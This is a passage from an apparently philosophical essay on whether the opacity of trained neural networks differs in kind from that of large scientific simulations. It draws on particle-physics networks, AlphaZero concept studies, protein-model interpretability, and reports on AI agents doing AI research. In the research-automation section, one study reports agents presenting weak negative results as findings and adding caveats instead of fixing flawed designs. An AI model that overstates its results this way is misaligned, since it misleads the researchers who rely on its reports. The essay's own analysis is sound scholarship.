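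The example also supports Humphreys less than either side noticed. At ten minutes a step, one person could redo those 10,000 steps by hand in about a year of full-time work, and de Prony's human computers could have done it sooner. So this simulation is opaque to anyone who has not done the work, but it is not essentially opaque, as a climate simulation is. If the two differ only in the number of steps, a supporter of the continuity view can fairly call that a difference of degree.

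### A disagreement about facts?

Humphreys and his critics hardly disagree about how simulations work. Frigg and Reiss accept that nobody follows the individual steps, and Humphreys accepts that the symbols keep their meaning. They differ mainly over what should count as philosophical and what should count as new. Humphreys more or less admits this. He says that a reply to the sceptics needs a criterion for each, and that his only test for a philosophical issue is its likeness to issues philosophers already recognise. He leaves readers to judge the novelty for themselves, and thinks that nothing in philosophy is ever entirely new.

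Frigg and Reiss tend to set a question aside once they have classed it as mathematical or psychological. Humphreys has the stronger argument. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are mathematics, and they changed what philosophers thought people could prove. Likewise, whether a person can follow a calculation may be a psychological fact, but it affects what that person is entitled to believe. Frigg and Reiss's concession also supports Humphreys, because not knowing why a simulation works is very close to what he means by opacity. He is right that they never use the word "opacity", but a little unfair to suggest that they overlooked the problem.

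But Frigg and Reiss are right about what the model represents. People wrote the equations of the double pendulum and decided what φ₁ stands for before any computer ran them. A physicist who thinks friction matters can point to the missing term, add it and run the program again. She can also derive the simple pendulum from the double one by locking the hinge. So somebody has the accurate account, the simplified version is derived from it, and critics can dispute it with reasons. Only the test of effort is a problem, and only for large simulations. This defence works because people gave the symbols their meanings, which nobody does for the weights of a neural network.

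### How close is fully automated science?

Humphreys' automated scenario is now close enough to consider. The best measurements come from AI companies, which now use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to do research on AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. They also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects people to supervise that system too.

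OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports its main figures. In October, agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks that involved running finished models.

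In other measurements, too, people and AI models work together. Anthropic estimated, partly from ratings by its own model Claude, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while people supervised. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a pilot in which people used one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random, to make a piece of training code run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

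Agents have done worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and companies have released stronger models since. But Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that it can't yet,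 based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

AI may be catching up with people in producing ideas. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

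So people and machines still share the research at these companies, though the machines' share is growing fast. Even complete automation would not by itself make the results impossible to understand. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could read the agents' papers and say which conclusions did not follow. People could also identify mistakes in the mathematical results from an internal AI model that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

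Such work may be hard to oversee because there is so much of it. In October, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which is more than one person could check line by line. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, reports that someone who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the system used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. A careful scientist would ask the same questions about a colleague's work, and an agent that keeps good records can supply the answers. Humphreys' predicament becomes more serious when the method is itself a trained network, because even a complete record of the network's calculations may not show what it has learned.

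## What is opaque in a trained neural network that is not opaque in a simulation?

Physicists at CERN's Large Hadron Collider simulate the traces that known and hypothetical particles would leave in a detector. They use neural networks to pick out, from around 600 million real collisions a second, the few that might contain something new. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke conclude that the simulations and the networks are opaque for different reasons, but that neither kind of opacity is new to science. Boge changed his view in a 2022 paper he wrote alone, where he concluded that part of the networks' opacity is new.

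### What Laplace's demon could see

Humphreys' two definitions of opacity, and the third level that Boge and Grünke added, differ in how many times and knowers they cover. In logical notation, with some detail left out, they are:

Opaque to *X* at time *t*: ∃*i* (*i* matters, and *X* does not know *i* at *t*)

Essentially opaque to *X*: ∀*t* ∃*i* (*i* matters, and *X* does not know *i* at *t*)

Fundamentally opaque: ∀*X* ∀*t* ∃*i* (*i* matters, and *X* does not know *i* at *t*)

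Here *i* is a piece of information about the process, ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". A program is essentially opaque to Anna if there is always at least one relevant fact about it that she does not know, though the fact can change. She could learn any single line of a huge program, but never all of the lines that matter. A program is fundamentally opaque if the same is true for every possible knower. The full definition of essential opacity also refers to the person's nature, so the program could stop being essentially opaque to Anna if she acquired a much larger mind. Boge and Grünke mention brain implants and uploading the mind to a supercomputer, but dismiss both as science fiction for now.

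They are not sure that anything is fundamentally opaque. Their candidate is a particle's exact velocity in Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which no conceivable experiment could reveal that velocity.

To decide whether simulations and networks are fundamentally opaque, they adapt a thought experiment from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect so vast that nothing would be uncertain to it. Their version of this intellect, often called Laplace's demon, only has to know what a program starts with and calculate vastly faster than any human. Programmers have laid down the rule for every step of a simulation and of a network's training, so the demon could work through both. Both are therefore opaque only to beings like us.

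This helps the continuity view only a little, because one can work through every step without understanding the result. Boge and Grünke admit that the demon would not gain insight just by carrying out the calculation, though they think it would be in an excellent position to gain some.

### A million lines of code

The ATLAS team's simulation passes each simulated collision through a chain of programs. One calculates the most violent encounter between the constituents of two protons. Others work out the shower of particles that follows, how these combine into larger particles, and how the unstable ones decay. The last program passes the surviving particles through a model of the detector, which draws on several branches of physics. A full simulation can depend on about a million lines of code in different programming languages. Translating this code into instructions the computer can execute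 may make it a hundred times longer, and presumably nobody will ever read it all.

The theory also leaves physicists with choices, such as whether to order the steps of a particle shower by angle or by momentum, and the two standard programs have traditionally done this differently. Physicists can't easily foresee how such choices will combine. The documentation is often sloppy, and so many people have contributed code that a user may not be able to ask whoever wrote a particular piece.

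Even so, Boge and Grünke think physicists overcome much of this opacity. About 250,000 of the lines are specific to ATLAS simulations, and these come with some 70,000 lines of comments. Teams test the components both separately and together. Each component is based on a model in physics, so physicists can also work out in advance how the components will interact. For instance, the program for the initial collision and the program for the shower can both generate the same final particles, so the simulation would count some outcomes twice. Physicists wrote a procedure that removes the duplicates. To do so, they had to know what the two programs were for, but they didn't have to understand all million lines of code.

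This optimism rests on a narrow definition of relevant information. Boge and Grünke count information as relevant only if it helps to justify accepting the result or gives insight into how the input leads to it. Most individual lines of code do neither. By this standard, a simulation that nobody can survey may still be fairly transparent, and the test of effort is less of a problem for large simulations than it seemed.

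Networks are also complex. A network that physicists tested on collision data in 2014 had five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) with 300 units each. A path through them uses one unit from each layer, so there are 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, possible paths. Boge and Grünke conclude that complexity makes a simulation opaque, but that a network's opacity also comes from the method itself. Scientists repeatedly tune a simulation themselves, whereas a network's weights change automatically, sometimes over tens of thousands of passes through the data, and nobody can work out from the final weights how they came about.

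A laboratory could save the weights after every step, so the missing history is not the deepest part of this problem. The record would show that each change followed from the training rule and was meant to reduce the loss. But it would not contain a physical reason for any change, whereas a physicist could give one for the procedure that prevents double counting.

### Why training is hard to follow

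*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) explains why even a full record of training may not help much. It compares the training of a network to complex systems in nature, such as populations of predators and prey, and traces what it calls learning opacity to three features that both have.

The outcome of training depends heavily on the initial weights, which developers draw at random from a distribution they choose. In one image-classification experiment, a network learned with one distribution but failed to learn at all with another that differed in a single setting. In an older experiment, a similar choice changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points.

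Training also involves feedback. The training rule's term ∂*L*/∂*w* for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, so changing one weight affects the next change to the rest. Predator and prey populations have similar feedback, because every successful hunt leaves fewer prey for the next.

The last feature is a network's sensitivity to its training data, including its order. How well networks learned to classify shapes depended on whether, and for how long, researchers first showed them easy examples such as squares and circles. In another study, researchers altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the change. The retrained network reversed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

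Unlike a biologist studying predators, a developer has an exact description of the system in the program. Yet developers often cannot predict even roughly how training will go without running it. Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of the process, not from cognitive limitation. This is too strong if Laplace's demon is the standard, because the demon could run the program in its head. A safer claim is that there may be no shortcut for anyone to find that predicts the result without running the training. The comparison with nature is also rather loose, because a tiny error in the starting position can ruin a forecast for a double pendulum, whereas the experiments on starting weights varied the distribution they were drawn from, not the individual weights.

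If Stein and Raidl are right, how-opacity is a familiar kind of difficulty, which supports the continuity view. But they deliberately leave aside the question of which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, though they expect a better understanding of training to help with it. So their argument does not address what-opacity, which is where Boge now sees the new problem.

### Where a model gets its meaning

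According to Boge (2022), people build a simulation from a conception of its target, such as the climate or a collision, and use it to predict data. With a neural network, they start from a conception of the data, and any deeper connection to the target has to come afterwards.

A very small network illustrates what he means. Suppose that a lamp on a staircase has a switch at each end, and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. A network with two hidden units can predict the lamp:

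*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

With one switch up, *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0, so *y* is 1 and the lamp is on. With both up, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so *y* is 0 and the lamp is off. The same network could apply a rule that a customer may use either of two vouchers but not both, because people decide what its inputs and output stand for. In the equation for a pendulum, by contrast, the intermediate quantities also have meanings.

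Boge therefore regards trained networks as instruments that predict but do not explain anything by themselves. He then distinguishes two kinds of opacity. How-opacity is not knowing how a network changes in response to data, and he agrees that this is continuous with the opacity of simulations. What-opacity is not knowing what about the data makes the network successful.

Boge relates how-opacity to three levels of transparency that the philosopher Kathleen Creel described in 2020. A person may know how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, or how the program ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. How-opacity can involve ignorance at any of these levels. As far as he can tell, what-opacity has no counterpart in simulations or any other scientific model.

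### What the collision networks had picked up

Much of his evidence comes from two particle physics experiments that Boge and Grünke had already described in detail. In the first, from 2014, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson trained the networks with five hidden layers on two kinds of simulated collisions. In one kind, a hypothetical heavy relative of the Higgs boson appears briefly and decays, while the other involves only known particles. Both leave the same debris, so a program has to tell them apart by subtler signs.

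Physicists can describe a collision at two levels. Low-level data are more or less what the detector measures, such as each particle's momentum across the beam. High-level data are quantities that physicists calculate from these because theory suggests that they matter. An important one is the mass of a particle that has already decayed, which they reconstruct from the energies *E* and momenta **p** of its two products:

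*m*² = (*E*₁ + *E*₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|²

Suppose two products fly off in opposite directions with equal momentum and 62.5 GeV of energy each. (Physicists use the GeV for both energy and mass.) The momenta cancel, so *m* equals the total energy, 125 GeV, which is the mass of the known Higgs boson. If many collisions give a value near 125 GeV, a Higgs boson was probably involved.

The programs trained on 2.6 million simulated collisions, and the final test used another 500,000. The study compared the deep networks with shallow networks, which have one hidden layer, and with boosted decision trees, which combine many short chains of yes-or-no questions. Even with only the low-level data, the deep networks clearly outperformed the other programs trained on both levels. Adding the high-level data improved the deep networks only slightly. Baldi and his colleagues inferred that the deep networks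 were learning from the low-level data what physicists had built into the high-level quantities.

Deep networks trained on only the high-level data did worse than those trained on only the low-level data. Physicists calculate the high-level quantities from the low-level ones, so their formulas must have left out useful information.

In the second experiment, from 2018, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek tried to find out which physical quantities a network was using. They simulated a hypothetical particle with a mass of 1,000 GeV that decays into an electron and its antiparticle, along with ordinary processes that produce the same pair. They made one quantity, such as mass, useless to the network by giving less weight to events with common values. If 200 of the new particle's events fall into one range of mass, each counts for 1/200, so every range ends up with the same total weight. If the network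 now does worse, it had probably been relying on mass.

They scored the network on a scale where 1 means it always tells the two kinds of event apart and 0.5 means it is guessing. For one version of the particle, flattening the mass lowered the score to about 0.5. For a version that interacts differently with left-handed and right-handed particles, the score stayed above 0.6, and fell to about 0.5 only when they also flattened a quantity related to the angles at which the electron and its antiparticle flew off. The network had used mass in the first case and both mass and angle in the second.

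These experiments show that people can build a network, supply all its data and still need to investigate what it has learned, but they do not show that it learned anything beyond human understanding. Mass and angle are ordinary physical quantities, and Chang and his colleagues knew to try them because they had designed the simulated particle. As Boge and Grünke point out, the method can rule out some hypotheses about the underlying physics, but it does not supply the right one.

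### Are there really two kinds of opacity?

Boge needs what-opacity to be distinct from how-opacity. He counts two aspects of opacity as independent if researchers can address them with separate sets of variables that refer to different features of the process. Chang and his colleagues, for example, varied physical quantities, and the details of the network's training did not matter.

Boge's example for how-opacity is a 2017 study by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby in which the subject matter was unimportant. They gave small networks an artificial task with 4,096 possible patterns of dots on a sphere, and measured how much information each layer carried about the pattern and about the correct answer. Early in training, the layers gained information about the answer. Later, over a much longer period, they lost information about the pattern that was irrelevant to the answer. Other researchers then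 found that this result depends heavily on which function the units apply, but Boge needs the study only as an example of the method.

The criterion shows that there are two questions, but not that either is new, because simulations can also meet it. A climate scientist can vary the assumptions about clouds to see how much they affect the forecast, and a programmer can check the code for errors without knowing anything about clouds. Boge anticipates a similar objection. He replies that in a simulation, the algorithm contains everything that makes the starting values lead to the result, whereas in a trained network, everything that makes the data lead to the prediction is in the weights and the rules for using them.

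A climate scientist can look up a simulation's equations for clouds and dispute them. Chang and his colleagues found that their network relied on mass, but it contained no equation for mass that they could look up.

### Balmer's formula

Boge and Grünke had their own argument that even this sort of ignorance is old. They compare a network that finds an unexplained pattern to Johann Balmer, who in 1885 found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. In modern units it is

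λ = 364.6 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in nanometres and *n* is a whole number greater than 2. For *n* = 3 the formula gives hydrogen's red line at 656 nanometres, and for *n* = 4 it gives a blue-green line at 486 nanometres. Balmer did not know why it worked. The explanation came later, from Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom and the quantum mechanics that followed.

Balmer's formula predicted wavelengths accurately without explaining them, but it fit on one line, so other physicists could test it on new values of *n* or ask why the number 4 was there. If a network had predicted the same wavelengths equally well, there might have been no formula for Bohr to explain. By 2022 Boge had separated the two problems himself. He wrote that scientists never know what causes a new phenomenon until they have a theory of it, and that this has nothing to do with deep learning as such.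 Balmer's case therefore does not count against what-opacity.

In the earlier paper, Boge and Grünke also speculated that the underlying physics might be fundamentally opaque. No known algorithm leads from a network's output to the right theory, so even Laplace's demon might be unable to find it. But no known algorithm leads from Balmer's formula to quantum mechanics either. They allowed that networks might still be special because physicists can ask a colleague, but not a machine, what guided a discovery. People can now ask language models such questions, but a network that only sorts collisions still outputs just a number.

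### Is it only a matter of size?

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist whose definition of training opacity Stein and Raidl discuss, doubts that neural networks have a special kind of opacity. His test is to take a model that everyone finds easy to understand, such as a small decision tree, add one property of neural networks, and see whether the model becomes opaque.

Søgaard argues that size can make a model opaque. If a decision tree has enough branches, nobody can say in general why it gives the answers it does. He does not think intermediate quantities without a direct meaning make a model opaque, because people handle such quantities all the time. Mass, for example, can serve as shorthand for volume times density. He also thinks that learning from small batches of examples can make it hard to say how a model's parameters came from its data, if the order of the batches affects the result.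 Some other learning methods share these properties, so he does not consider this opacity unique to neural networks.

The lamp network supports Søgaard's objection. A reader soon sees that *h*₁ counts the switches that are up and that *h*₂ is above zero only when both are, though nobody has to assign a meaning to these hidden units in advance. If larger networks differ from this one only in scale, what-opacity is a matter of degree. Søgaard does not say exactly how his categories relate to Boge's, but his objection, unlike Stein and Raidl's argument, bears on what a network has learned.

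Size is only part of the explanation, though. A decision tree for diagnosing illness could have a million branches, each testing something that has a name, such as whether the patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. A doctor could not survey the whole tree, but could still pick a branch and argue that its threshold is wrong. In a large network, the intermediate quantities have no names, and the combination of this with size is harder to deal with than either alone. Søgaard answers a similar point by saying that he knows of no small model that is opaque in this way, however it was trained. That suggests that size is necessary for this kind of opacity, but not that all large models have it.

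His claim that other methods share the problem counts against Boge's view that neural networks are unique, but it is a weaker objection to the difference view. That view is about accurate models that people cannot read, and it could include any learning method that produces them.

### How much theory goes into a network?

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, quotes the contrast between starting from a target and starting from data as an example of the mistaken belief that machine learning is free of theory. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include any prior conception of the subject. In this sense, people use theory when they formulate the problem, collect and prepare the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. AlphaFold2's developers, for instance, gave the program comparisons between related proteins. Biologists already knew that when two amino acids tend to change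 together during evolution, they may touch in the folded protein.

Andrews also appeals to the no free lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible patterns. A method that works well must therefore involve assumptions that suit the patterns in its data. Andrews adds that new tools, including computer simulation, have often changed where theory enters science.

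Boge's own evidence supports this criticism. The 2014 collision networks learned from simulated events, which physicists had generated from their theories and labelled by the process they had simulated. A conception of the target therefore shaped the training data from the start. Boge accepts much of this and describes at length the concepts that go into preparing collision data, but his contrast between networks and simulations is still too sharp.

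But people can know the theory that goes into a network without knowing what the network learns in training. Chang and his colleagues had generated every collision from a theory they understood, and they still had to run an experiment to find out what the network was using. Andrews argues well against the claim that networks start without theory, but what-opacity does not depend on that claim.

What-opacity may also depend partly on what people want from a network, and not only on its being a network. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a machine in which water running between tanks stood for money moving through the British economy. He wanted people to see how the economy worked, so he gave each tank a meaning. Someone who only wants to sort collisions has no such reason to give each hidden unit a meaning, but some neuroscientists use networks as models of human vision and compare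 the layers with stages of processing in the brain. However, Phillips could label his tanks because he already had a theory of the economy, whereas scientists exploring something unknown may have no labels to give.

This last situation worried Boge most. He imagined a network that learns without labels and picks out an unexpected group of collisions that physicists would need a new concept to understand. Physicists could flatten known quantities one after another, but not one that nobody had defined. Michael Faraday took about two decades to develop his concept of magnetic lines of force, even though he could see the patterns he was trying to describe.

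In 2022 Boge suggested that physicists might plausibly face this in the near future, but he did not claim that it had already happened. The closest case in his evidence is the useful information that the high-level quantities used in 2014 had left out. That information may have been just a combination of familiar quantities that nobody had thought to calculate.

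## Can people learn what an AI model has learned?

To support the view that AI opacity differs in kind from the complexity of science, a network's content must stay out of reach even after people have made a serious effort to understand it. Chess is a good test case because programs have long been stronger than any person and researchers can count how often a player finds the right move. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them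 to grandmasters.

### Getting a concept out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses this to explore how the game might continue. In any position, the program therefore ends up with a line of play that it prefers and others that it has rated lower. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations, the numbers its units produce, along the preferred line and along a worse one. They looked for a list of numbers **v** that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step:

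make |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … as small as possible, with **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ at every step

Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations on the preferred and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. If three units produce 2, 1 and 0 on the preferred line and 1, 1 and 3 on the worse one, then **v** = (1, 0, 0) gives the lines scores of 2 and 1. Keeping the total small makes most of the numbers in **v** zero, so the score depends on few units. A **v** of all zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so the search needs another rule to exclude it. When a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

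Each such **v** is a candidate concept, and the researchers don't have to specify beforehand what it represents. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also chose layers where the activations varied in more independent ways across AlphaZero's games than across grandmasters' games. In one layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

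The researchers next tested whether another AI could learn the concept. They took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

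To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining **v** from the main patterns of activation in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This eliminated another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of candidates survived both tests. A concept that is novel in this narrow sense may not be hard for people to understand. It could have passed because AlphaZero reaches kinds of position that people seldom play.

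### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

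| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows the kind of idea a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.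 The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it can't be much more than that. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of how much chance could affect the average) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because an ordinary calculation gives at least 0.3 if eight results go up, three stay level and two go down, all by whole puzzles. The gain is probably still not just luck, but the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might start looking for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with players of this standard. They compared the AI student's training with training on random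 positions, but had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's plans and comment on them sensibly. One explained that a quiet queen move stopped a knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later advance. But nobody managed to state the concept the puzzles had in common. The researchers say it is hard to label these concepts without oversimplifying them, and that the link between two of their examples may not be obvious. So people may be able to learn to use part of what a network has learned without being able to say what it is.

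The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero is learnable. The discarded candidates included familiar ideas and quirks of single positions, so they don't measure what people could never grasp. But the researchers kept only concepts that another AI could learn, and searched only for those that a single **v** could represent. Other chess networks may contain more that is unfamiliar. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, the ones that make the network strong.

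### Findings from scientific models

People can sometimes check what they find in a scientific network against a known equation. *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, by Boge and de Regt, describes a network that Iten and colleagues trained in 2020 to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum with friction. The network had to pass everything through a very narrow layer. The researchers found that the units in this layer tracked the two constants in the pendulum's equation, one for the restoring force and one for the friction, although nobody had given the network the equation. Another version, trained on the positions of the planets and the sun as seen from the earth, learned to encode the planets' angles as seen from the sun.

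Physicists already had these concepts, so they knew what to look for. In other cases they had also built part of the answer into the network. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of the solar system. Beisbart points out in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

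Work on protein models comes closer to what the difference view says is impossible. In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Elana Simon and James Zou studied ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite ESM-2's activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a single layer, up to 2,548 of these features matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. At most 46 of ESM-2's individual units matched any such concept. One feature responded to a short pattern called the Nudix box. It was also strongly active for a protein that a standard database did not list as having the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the protein has it. The discovery is small, but anyone who knows the pattern can check the sequence for it.

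About three quarters of the layer's roughly 10,000 features did not match a known concept. Some of these may mean nothing, while others may represent things that biologists know but the database does not record, or things that nobody knows yet. The figure also does not measure how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions.

In January 2026 the AI company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported that an AI model that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood relied heavily on the length of the fragments. They described this as a new kind of marker for the disease. A laboratory can measure fragment length without any AI, so other researchers can test the claim on new patients and argue about why the lengths differ. For this one finding, people have all the legibility that supporters of the difference view ask for, though the explanation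 may not capture everything the model was doing.

### Do accurate models end up with the same concepts?

If accurate models all tended towards the same concepts, and these included people's concepts, networks might get easier to read as they improved. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed something like the first condition. Their "Platonic representation hypothesis" is that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, which here are pictures and text.

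To test this, Huh and his colleagues took pictures with captions and compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the image model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the text model, then measured what fraction of the two lists matched. If two lists of ten share two entries, the score is 0.2. Text models that were better at predicting text generally had more overlap with image models. But the best scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

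Later evidence is mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between the internal codes of different text models without showing it a single matching pair, which would hardly be possible if the codes had nothing in common. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued in 2026 that the usual measures of agreement tend to give larger networks higher scores whether or not they agree. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

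Even if models fully converged with each other, they might not converge with people. Text models learn from what people write, and image models mostly from what people choose to photograph, so we should expect some overlap with human concepts. AlphaZero is better evidence of convergence with people, because it rediscovered human chess concepts without learning from any human games.

There is also evidence that different networks converge on features people do not notice. Someone can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a network will classify it as a gibbon. Networks of many different designs can be fooled this way. Boge and de Regt discuss an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that suggests this is more than a simple defect. Ilyas and colleagues made training images in which the only useful clues left were fragile ones that such tiny changes destroy.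 A network trained on these images still did very well on ordinary photographs, so the clues were real regularities in the pictures, though people do not see them. Boge and de Regt, following the philosopher Cameron Buckner, think that networks might do well in science partly because they use features that people would never pick out.

That possibility is the strongest support for the difference view, but it has not been established. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the fragile clues exist and measured how useful they are, but a physicist might still find a way to describe such a clue. A feature can be invisible to the eye and still have a precise definition, as the mass of a decayed particle does.

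### Sullivan on the link between model and world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from a model without first learning how the model works. She thinks they are usually stopped by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, which she calls "link uncertainty".

Her first example is a model of segregation that doesn't involve neural networks. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, although the rule never required more than 30%. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a computer or a chessboard, or in which programming language. But the result showed only how segregation could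 come about. To explain actual cities, researchers needed evidence that people move for such reasons, and knowing more about the model would not have provided it. Limited evidence came years later.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she regards as equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong and the network can add to their understanding. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of the disease. This suggests the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions rather than disease. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites.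 Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it identified the gay person correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network was also using grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The comparison shows that understanding can vary when opacity stays the same. To show that opacity is harmless, Sullivan would need to keep the link fixed and vary the opacity. People also had to find out something about what the third network had learned to know that it was using grooming. Sullivan accepts that people need a rough idea of which features a network relies on, which they can get from methods such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced its answer. So her claim is that they can do without the details. That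 is more plausible, but what-opacity (not knowing what in the data makes a network succeed) remains an obstacle in exactly the cases where the link is weak.

For example, physicists trained a network to compress and rebuild images of ordinary sprays of particles, hoping that poor rebuilding would reveal anything new. In simulations, it flagged the sprays from top quarks, a heavy kind of particle, as unusual. But Boge and de Regt report that when Finke and colleagues trained the network on top quarks and tested whether it could flag the ordinary sprays, it did worse than picking at random. It had apparently learned to rebuild simple images better than complicated ones, and the top-quark images were more complicated. The physicists discovered this by investigating what the network responded to, though Sullivan could call it a failure of the link between model and world.

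### Beisbart and Boge on explanation

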